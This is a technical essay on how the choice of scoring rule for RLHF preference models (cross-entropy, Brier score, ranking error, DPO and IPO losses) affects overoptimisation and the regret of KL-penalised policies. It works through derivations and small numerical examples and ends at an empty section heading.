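# Scoring rules for preference models and the quality of the policies they train

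## Preference models, policy optimisation and scoring rules

A preference model predicts which of two responses to the same prompt a person would prefer. Developers of language models use such predictions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a clear summary or a helpful answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the procedure into three steps: collect human judgements on a model's outputs, fit a reward model to those judgements, and optimise the language model for outputs that the reward model scores highly. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and the difference between two scores yields a predicted preference. Developers now also use automatic checks of correctness and rewards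 based on rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats rubric-based rewards as a generalisation of these checks.

### From comparisons to a training loss

An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, often on a graded scale. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an early eight-point scale running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint for ties. The developers then discarded the grades and kept only a binary label, "chosen" or "rejected", which is still common. The label is relative, so both responses may be wrong and the chosen one may only be less wrong.

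To turn such labels into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

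where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 3 a probability of 0.95. Adding the same constant to every response under a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a reward.

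The training loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Suppose the data hold $n$ comparisons, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. If the labels are independent given the rewards, the probability of the whole set is the product of the $n$ individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns maximisation into minimisation:

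$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed preference. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. As Lambert describes, $r_\theta$ is in practice a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response, and developers usually train it for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

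### Two ways to use the scores

The first use is to change the language model itself. Call the language model before optimisation the base policy, $\pi_0$: for each prompt it is a probability distribution over responses. Maximising the reward alone would let the new policy $\pi$ drift anywhere, so developers charge a cost for moving away from $\pi_0$, in the form of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's responses of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. For each prompt the objective is

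$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_0) - r/\beta]$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

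with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it with the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and with work in control theory by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s, which the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered on its own.

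Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Like the Bradley-Terry probability, the optimal policy depends only on reward gaps, but it divides them by $\beta$ before exponentiating. If the base policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the one with the higher reward by 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ also amplifies the reward model's errors. Overstating a gap by 0.5 distorts the odds by a factor of 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 148 at $\beta = 0.1$.

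The other use, best-of-N sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. A developer draws $N$ responses from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every reward, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change the selection. Under the KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. An error in the size of the gap between two rewards can therefore do serious harm under the KL penalty and none in best-of-N sampling. Lowering $\beta$ or raising $N$ increases the optimisation pressure.

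### Scoring rules

Cross-entropy is a scoring rule, one of a large class of functions that statisticians developed for weather forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a predicted probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the true probability is $q$ minimises their expected loss by reporting $q$, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats higher scores as better, but most later work, and everything below, treats the score as a loss, so lower is better.

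Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950 because he wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. For a comparison, it is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the preference that the annotator expressed. Ranking accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of response pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Its complement, ranking error, is 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 for a pair in the right order. The first two columns of numbers below show the loss for a model that gave one response a probability of 0.8. The last two show the average loss when annotators prefer that response 70% of the time.

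| Loss | 0.8, and the annotator agrees | 0.8, and the annotator disagrees | True 0.7, reported 0.7 | True 0.7, reported 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $-\log p$ | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Brier score, $(1-p)^2$ | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Ranking error | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so they penalise an overconfident report of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. Ranking error is proper but not strictly so, because any report above 0.5 gives the same expected error of 0.30. A reward model can therefore have the best attainable ranking accuracy even if all its reward gaps are the wrong size. This may not matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the rewards, but the KL-penalised solution depends on the size of the gaps because it exponentiates the reward. Among other differences between proper losses, cross-entropy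 is unbounded, while the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, distinguish two uses of a loss. In estimation, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to minimise the average loss on training data; maximum likelihood is the special case in which the loss is cross-entropy. In evaluation, the loss is used to judge which of two finished models is better. Every strictly proper rule leads estimation to the same answer if data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to contain the true distribution, but the answers differ when data are finite. In evaluation, rules can disagree even with infinite data, because finished models are nearly always imperfect and, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently.

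Scoring rules can easily rank the same two preference models differently. Suppose that on ten comparisons, model A gives a probability of 0.6 to the observed preference every time, while model B gives 0.95 on nine of them and 0.005 on the tenth. A has the better cross-entropy (0.51 against 0.58) and ranking accuracy (100% against 90%), but B has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.16). The three measures penalise B's one bad miss differently, and propriety does not determine which penalty is right for a model that will be used to train a policy.

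Developers usually train reward models with cross-entropy and then compare the finished models by ranking accuracy on a fixed labelled set, without much argument for doing so. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) questioned the use of accuracy for this comparison after finding that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality.

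### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the reward model's score but lowers true quality. It happens because reward models have errors, and past some point stronger optimisation finds responses that exploit those errors faster than it finds good ones. With an exact reward model, stronger optimisation could only raise the true reward. Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

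Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of a human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them using reinforcement learning and best-of-N. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

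With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to each proxy and each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then declines. The divergence for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, so the fit over that further range was a real prediction. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned hardly anything.

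Two of their side results bear on the choice of a loss. They guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss, and found weak evidence for this. If this held generally, average cross-entropy would be enough to predict how well a reward model withstands optimisation. But their proxies shared an architecture, a training loss and a source of labels, so the result is little evidence about models that reach the same loss by making different kinds of error. Their analysis of noise suggests that the kind of error does matter. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the expected gold score, only more slowly than the proxy score. Since the gold score fell in their experiments, the errors must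 have had some more harmful structure.

In these reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include the penalty in 2026.

The pattern seen with a synthetic gold model also appears with human data. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct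 Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve as for reinforcement learning to such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues could not cleanly describe the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law in which the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 nats. The paper's upper bound on the gain holds however one fits the reward model, but it comes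 from an idealised setting in which the rewards of different responses are independent and a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. A better loss may still help, because the bound limits only what the data can support, and how much of that a given reward model delivers depends on where its errors lie.

### The average pair and the selected response

The training loss is an average over labelled pairs. In the simplest version of the procedure, which Casper and colleagues formalise, those pairs come from the base policy, so each response's weight in the loss is roughly proportional to how often the base policy produces it. The optimiser instead weights responses by their scores. Under the KL penalty, a response's weight grows with $\exp(r/\beta)$, and best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring response.

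The winner in best-of-1,000 sampling typically comes from about the top 0.1% of the base policy's responses, by the reward model's ranking. Among 100,000 labelled pairs of random draws from the same policy, about 200 contain at least one response from that top 0.1%, and the expected number containing two is 0.1. A reward model could order all 200 pairs wrongly and lose only 0.2 percentage points of ranking accuracy. Its average cross-entropy might also barely change, provided it was not too confident in its mistakes. Yet almost all the selected responses would come from the region where it was wrong.

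Developers reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons on the current model's outputs and retraining, but each round of optimisation moves the policy again. The question is whether a loss function can give more weight to the outputs the optimiser will favour, and which losses and metrics, computed on labelled pairs, reward the accuracy that keeps policy regret small. Policy regret is the true reward lost by optimising the reward model instead of the true reward.

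## What proper losses reward in a pairwise comparison

Strictly proper losses all have the same best prediction for a pair of responses, but they differ in how heavily they penalise other predictions. The choice of loss therefore influences which errors training removes from an imperfect reward model. Two results from statistics describe all proper losses, one through the geometry of convex functions and the other through decisions.

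### Excess loss as a distance from a tangent

Let $q$ be the true probability that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $p$ be the model's prediction. Write $\ell_1(p)$ for the loss when the annotator picks $y_1$ and $\ell_0(p)$ for the loss when the annotator picks $y_2$. The expected loss is

$$S(p,q) = q\,\ell_1(p) + (1-q)\,\ell_0(p).$$

For a fixed prediction $p$, this is a straight line in $q$. Propriety means that at each $q$, no line lies below the one for the honest prediction $p=q$. The lowest attainable expected loss, $G(q) = S(q,q)$, is therefore the lower edge of a family of straight lines. Such an edge is always concave, and the line for prediction $p$ touches it at $q=p$. The excess loss, meaning the expected loss above the lowest attainable, is the vertical distance at $q$ between that tangent line and the curve. With $\phi = -G$, which is convex, and assuming that $\phi$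 has a derivative, this distance is

$$S(p,q) - G(q) = \phi(q) - \phi(p) - \phi'(p)\,(q-p).$$

The right-hand side is the Bregman divergence of $\phi$. The statistician Leonard Savage set out this representation in 1971. Conversely, any convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 yields a proper loss, and a strictly convex one yields a strictly proper loss.

For cross-entropy, $G$ is the entropy of a biased coin, and the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true coin and the predicted one. For the Brier score, $G(q) = q(1-q)$ and the excess is $(p-q)^2$. For ranking error, $G(q) = \min(q, 1-q)$, whose graph is two straight lines that meet in a peak at one half. Because the lines are straight, all predictions on the same side of one half have the same tangent, so the excess is zero on the correct side and $|2q-1|$ on the wrong side. Ranking error is therefore proper but not strictly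 proper.

### Proper losses as mixtures of decisions

Suppose someone uses the prediction to decide whether to replace response $y_2$ with $y_1$. The loss is $c$ if they replace $y_2$ when the annotator prefers it, and $1-c$ if they keep $y_2$ when the annotator prefers $y_1$. Replacing has the lower expected loss when $(1-q)\,c < q\,(1-c)$, which simplifies to $q > c$. So $c$ is the threshold for replacing $y_2$. A bare majority is enough at $c = 0.5$, while $c = 0.99$ requires near-unanimity.

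Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave the most general form of a result that connects such decisions with scoring rules. Essentially every proper loss for a two-way outcome is a weighted mixture of these decision costs, with a weight $\omega(c) \ge 0$ on each threshold. A wrong prediction causes a wrong decision only if the threshold lies between $p$ and $q$, and the expected cost of that wrong decision is $|q-c|$. So the excess loss is

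$$S(p,q) - G(q) = \int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)} |q-c|\;\omega(c)\,dc.$$

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, worked out the weights for the common losses. Cross-entropy has the weight $\omega(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0 or 1. The Brier score has a constant weight. Ranking error has all its weight at $c = 0.5$.

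Cross-entropy gives the threshold 0.99 25 times the weight of the threshold 0.5, so it rewards a model for telling a 98% preference from a 99.8% one. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it rewards distinctions among near-certainties much less. Ranking accuracy rewards a model only for identifying the majority's choice. Buja and colleagues are wary of heavy weight at the extremes, because a model that cannot fit everything may classify badly at both ends of the scale when it is trained to classify well at both.

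Buja and colleagues also place these losses in a single family, whose symmetric form has weight proportional to $[c(1-c)]^{a-1}$. Cross-entropy is the case $a=0$, the Brier score is $a=1$, and ranking error is the limit as $a$ goes to infinity. At $a=-\tfrac12$ the family contains the exponential loss used in boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers. Exponential loss depends even more on extreme probabilities than cross-entropy does, and they argue that boosting probably succeeds despite this loss.

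The weight $\omega$ depends only on the preference probability, so any choice of $\omega$ treats two terrible responses the same as two excellent ones if both pairs have the same preference probability. Giving more weight to some levels of response quality requires a different construction.

### The same losses measured in reward gaps

A policy optimiser works with reward gaps, so the penalties need translating. Under the Bradley-Terry model a gap $\Delta$ corresponds to the probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, and a small change $\delta$ in the gap changes the probability by about $q(1-q)\,\delta$. Buja and colleagues show that, near the truth, the excess of any smooth proper loss is about $\tfrac12\,\omega(q)\,(p-q)^2$. Combining the two gives

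$$\text{excess loss} \approx \tfrac12\,\omega(q)\,[q(1-q)]^2\,\delta^2,$$

which for cross-entropy is $\tfrac12\,q(1-q)\,\delta^2$. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Cross-entropy is thus nearly flat for large gaps.

Estimating a true gap of 0 as 2 produces 0.434 nats of excess cross-entropy. Estimating a true gap of 4 as 6 produces 0.020 nats, about a twentieth as much for an error of the same size. The table includes the other losses.

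| Loss | Weight at $c=0.99$ relative to $c=0.5$ | Excess: true gap 0, estimated 2 | Excess: true gap 4, estimated 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 127 | 0.543 | 0.144 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy | 25 | 0.434 | 0.020 | 21 |
| Brier score | 1 | 0.145 | 0.0002 | 600 |
| Ranking error | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Cross-entropy puts a lot of weight on extreme thresholds, but it is still flat where probabilities are extreme. The logistic function compresses large gaps, so gaps from 4 to 6 all give probabilities between 0.982 and 0.998. Cross-entropy's weight $1/(c(1-c))$ exactly cancels this compression, so thresholds measured in gaps all count equally, but the penalty for a wrong decision, $|q-c|$, is still tiny when both probabilities are close to 1. The Brier score doesn't correct for the compression at all, so it is far flatter.

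For large gaps the penalty is also lopsided. The penalty for understating a gap of 4 as 2 is 0.073 nats, more than three times the penalty for overstating it as 6. Even overstating it as 14 adds only 0.16 nats, well below the penalty for mistaking a tie for a gap of 2. A reward model can therefore greatly exaggerate its clear preferences and still have a good average cross-entropy. But overstating a gap by 2 distorts the KL-penalised policy's odds by the same factor whether the true gap was 0 or 4. The reward lost also depends on how often the base policy produces each response, which the loss on a single pair doesn't account for.

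For a proper loss to penalise small gap errors equally whatever the true gap, the formula above requires $\omega(c) \propto 1/[c(1-c)]^2$, or $a=-1$ in the family of Buja and colleagues. If $m$ is the predicted gap in favour of the response that the annotator chose, the resulting loss is $e^{-m} - m$. This loss is very hard to use. One label that contradicts a predicted gap of 6 adds over 400 to the loss, so a few careless annotators could dominate training. The loss also has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as correct predictions grow more confident. Buja and colleagues knew of no proposed loss that was unbounded below, and the lowest $a$ they found in use was boosting's $-\tfrac12$.

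Some of the flatness comes from the data. Excess cross-entropy is also the average evidence that one label provides against the wrong estimate. Starting from even odds, it takes about 7 labels on average to reach 20 to 1 odds in favor of a true gap of 0 over an estimate of 2, and about 150 to reach the same odds for a true gap of 4 over an estimate of 6. A different loss can change how a limited model uses this evidence, but it cannot add more.

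### Links and composite losses

Converting reward gaps to probabilities requires a link function, which is chosen separately from the loss. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) defines a proper composite loss as a proper loss combined with a strictly increasing link, which maps probabilities to the scale of the model's output. The inverse link turns that output into a probability, which the proper loss then scores. The usual reward-model loss combines cross-entropy with the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model.

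Changing the link affects training even when the proper loss stays the same. Suppose a model trained with the Brier score and the logistic link scores the chosen response 5 points below the rejected one. The gradient on this pair is about 75 times smaller than under cross-entropy, because the Brier score is already close to its maximum of 1. The model will be slow to correct its worst mistakes, though it will also be less sensitive to wrong labels. This combination isn't convex in the score gap, and gradient descent can stall on badly misranked pairs.

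Each smooth, strictly proper loss has a canonical link, $\ell_0(p) - \ell_1(p)$, that makes the loss convex in the gap. For cross-entropy, the link is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the inverse of the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function to convert the gap into a preference probability, so cross-entropy is convex in the gap under that model. For the Brier score, the link is $2p-1$, so the preference probability rises linearly with the gap until it reaches 1.

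Many training losses skip the probabilities and start from a function $f(m)$ of the margin $m$, the predicted gap in favour of the chosen response. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, characterised the margin losses that are proper composite losses. The key step is short. If annotators choose $y_1$ with probability $q$, training minimises $q f(m) + (1-q) f(-m)$, and at the minimum

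$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{f'(-m)}{f'(m)}.$$

The shape of $f$ therefore determines how to read a learned gap as a probability. For $f(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ the ratio is $e^m$, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) characterises a class of consistent margin losses by their derivatives, each of which is the cross-entropy derivative multiplied by a function with the same value at $m$ and $-m$. The multiplier may depend on the size of the predicted gap but not on which response the annotator chose. Giving extra weight only to misranked pairs breaks this condition, and the trained gaps no longer match the true Bradley-Terry probabilities.

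### How much freedom the theory allows

The choice of loss also matters for methods that train a policy without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It solves the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward, so that any policy $\pi$ implies a reward gap

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

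between the chosen and rejected responses. DPO puts this gap into the cross-entropy loss and trains the policy directly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats DPO and two of its relatives, IPO and SLiC, as one family that differs only in the function applied to the margin. The differences can be large. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until the margin reaches a set value and is zero from there on. On a single pair, its minimum reveals which response the majority prefers but not the size of the majority.

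Most DPO variants change the loss but still justify it by the Bradley-Terry model. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bradley-Terry with a much broader class of choice models, in which the probability of choosing one response over another is any strictly increasing function of their difference in utility. Annotators may also abstain, so the two choice probabilities can add up to less than one. The main theorem states that for any strictly increasing function $\psi$, applied to minus the reward gap, and any strictly increasing choice function, some strictly proper loss connects them. One can therefore pick the training loss and the model of human choice independently.

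The theorem holds because propriety links the two halves of a loss, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$. The slope of either half determines the weight $\omega$, which determines the other half up to a constant. Almost any increasing function can therefore serve as one half of some proper loss. The argument does not use convexity, but it does require monotonicity because $\omega$ cannot be negative, so moving a prediction further from what the annotator chose must never reduce the loss.

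The loss and the link can be chosen less freely in practice than the theorem may suggest. Ordinary training applies the same $\psi$ whichever response wins, so $\psi$ appears in both halves of the loss, but the theorem guarantees a proper loss with $\psi$ in only one half. For example, if training uses the logistic loss but human choices follow $\sigma(2\Delta)$ instead of $\sigma(\Delta)$, a response that 73% of annotators prefer gets a gap of 1, which this choice model converts to a probability of 88%. The order of the two responses is still right, but the probability is wrong. Ordinary training recovers the true probabilities only if the loss is symmetric under the chosen link, so the two cannot be chosen independently.

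Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a non-convex loss that resembles the exponential loss but levels off at a ceiling for badly misranked pairs. They used it to train a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, then had an automatic judge compare that model's answers with those of a model trained on the ordinary exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained on the non-convex loss won 44.6% of comparisons with a ceiling of 10, 54.5% with 6 and 53.0% with 3. Results this close to half suggest that non-convexity did no great harm here, but they're weak evidence of any benefit.

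### Near-certain preferences and the squared loss

The monotonicity requirement rules out one well-known method. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which penalises the policy for making the gap too large as well as too small. In terms of the implied reward gap $m$, and up to a constant factor, its loss on a comparison is

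$$\left(m - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Cross-entropy fails when annotators always agree. If everybody prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then never produces $y_2$, however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty has no effect. With few labels, this can also happen when annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer $y_1$, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time, and a pair with only one label will always look unanimous.

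Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and one label per pair, with $y_a$ beating $y_b$ and $y_c$, and $y_b$ beating $y_c$. DPO converged to always producing $y_a$ at every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the base policy when $\beta$ was large. If the base policy produces two responses equally often and the preference between them is unanimous, IPO's optimal policy produces the better one with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This is 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$, so $\beta$ again controls the distance from the base policy. These are toy problems without a language model, so they demonstrate the mechanism more than its practical importance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected, because developers regularise the reward model and it never fits the infinite gaps.

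IPO is closer to a proper loss than its exclusion suggests. If the gap $m$ is converted to a probability by $p = m + \tfrac12$, then $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ equals $(1-p)^2$, the Brier score. On a single pair with divided opinion, the loss is minimized at a gap of $q - \tfrac12$, which makes $p$ equal to the true probability $q$. The loss violates monotonicity only for gaps above one half, where $p$ exceeds 1 and is no longer a probability. Buja and colleagues had already warned that squared error with a linear link often produces estimates outside the range from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues point out that the monotone version of the loss is flat for gaps above one half, whereas IPO's loss rises again.

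That rise stops a unanimous label from pushing the gap to infinity, but it also pulls back a policy that has correctly learned a much larger gap from other comparisons. All unanimous pairs get the same target, whether the chosen response is slightly or vastly better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes a related limit of IPO, which shifts the log-odds between two responses by a fixed margin from their value under the base policy. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin multiplies the odds by about 150. If the base policy produces the rejected response 3,000 times as often as the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss on that pair still produces the rejected response about 20 times as often.

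### Which errors a limited model makes

With enough data and a sufficiently rich model, minimizing any strictly proper loss recovers the true preference probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the data. If the link function is also correct, it recovers the reward gaps too. When the model can't represent the true probabilities, the loss determines how the model's errors are distributed among the pairs.

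Suppose a very simple reward model has one parameter, $w$, and that half the comparisons have a true gap of 1 and the other half a true gap of 4. The model can only predict $w$ for the first kind of pair and $2w$ for the second, so it can't get both right. With unlimited labels, the losses lead to these estimates:

| Training loss | Estimate of the gap of 1 | Estimate of the gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
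| Brier score | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.42 | 2.84 |
| Exponential | 1.55 | 3.10 |
| Squared error in the gap itself | 1.80 | 3.60 |

The last row is a useful reference, although it needs the true gaps as targets, which comparisons don't provide. Any model with a positive $w$ has perfect ranking accuracy, so all four do, and all would select the same response in best-of-N sampling. KL-penalised training would produce a different policy from each. The Brier score fits the small gap best because probabilities change fastest there, and it understates the large gap by 1.5 points. Exponential loss reduces the error on the large gap but increases it on the small one.

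Buja and colleagues recommend choosing weights that suit the decision, which means concentrating $\omega$ around the threshold if only one matters. They expect this to help most when the model is too simple for the data, and less when the model is flexible. A reward model built from a large language model is flexible, but it may still err badly where comparisons are scarce. Their advice assumes that the relevant threshold is known, but policy optimisation has no single threshold, because how much an error matters depends on $\beta$, the base policy and the other responses to the same prompt.

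## How reward errors become worse policies

For a KL-penalised policy, the objective itself determines what each reward error costs. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model's score, and let $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ be the policies that maximise the penalised objective under each. The algebra behind the formula for the optimal policy also shows that any policy $\pi$ falls short of the best attainable objective by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. For one prompt, the policy regret is therefore

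$$\text{Regret} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

### The loss implied by the KL penalty

The regret can also be written in terms of rewards. Define

$$A(r) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\big],$$

which is the highest value the objective can reach if $r$ is the true reward. $A$ is convex, and its derivative with respect to the reward of one response is the probability that the optimal policy gives that response. Substituting the formulas for $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ into the regret gives

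$$\text{Regret} = A(r^*) - A(\hat r) - \sum_y \hat\pi(y)\,\big(r^*(y) - \hat r(y)\big).$$

Regret is the height of $A$ at $r^*$ above its tangent at $\hat r$, so it is a Bregman divergence. The excess of a proper loss is also a Bregman divergence, but for comparisons it comes from a convex function of one preference probability, whereas $A$ depends on $\beta$, the base policy and the rewards of all responses to the prompt.

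Write $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$ for the error and $\pi_t$ for the optimal policy under the reward $r^* + t\Delta$, which moves from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The second derivatives of $A$ are variances and covariances divided by $\beta$, which gives

$$\text{Regret} = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)\,dt \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)}{2\beta},$$

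where the approximation holds for small errors. Adding a constant to every score under a prompt, which comparisons cannot detect, leaves the variance unchanged and costs nothing. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) makes a similar point about simulators: one that underestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. What matters is how unevenly the error falls on the responses that the optimal policy produces.

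*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the regret is at most $1/\beta$ times the mean squared error under a policy between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, so halving a small error cuts the regret to a quarter. (The lemma also states an equality with the variance that omits a factor of about one half for small errors, but the upper bound still holds.) Earlier analyses treated regret as proportional to the error, which implied that a regret of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to $1/\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the squared-error form to tasks with several steps.

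The small-error formula can fail badly for rare responses. Suppose that $\beta = 0.5$ and the optimal policy produces some response one time in a thousand. If the reward model overrates that response by 5, the new policy produces it 96% of the time and the regret is 3.2. If the model underrates it by 5, the regret is 0.0005. The formula gives 0.025 in both cases. Overrating a rare response is much worse because the policy then produces it more often.

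### Two models with equal losses and unequal regret

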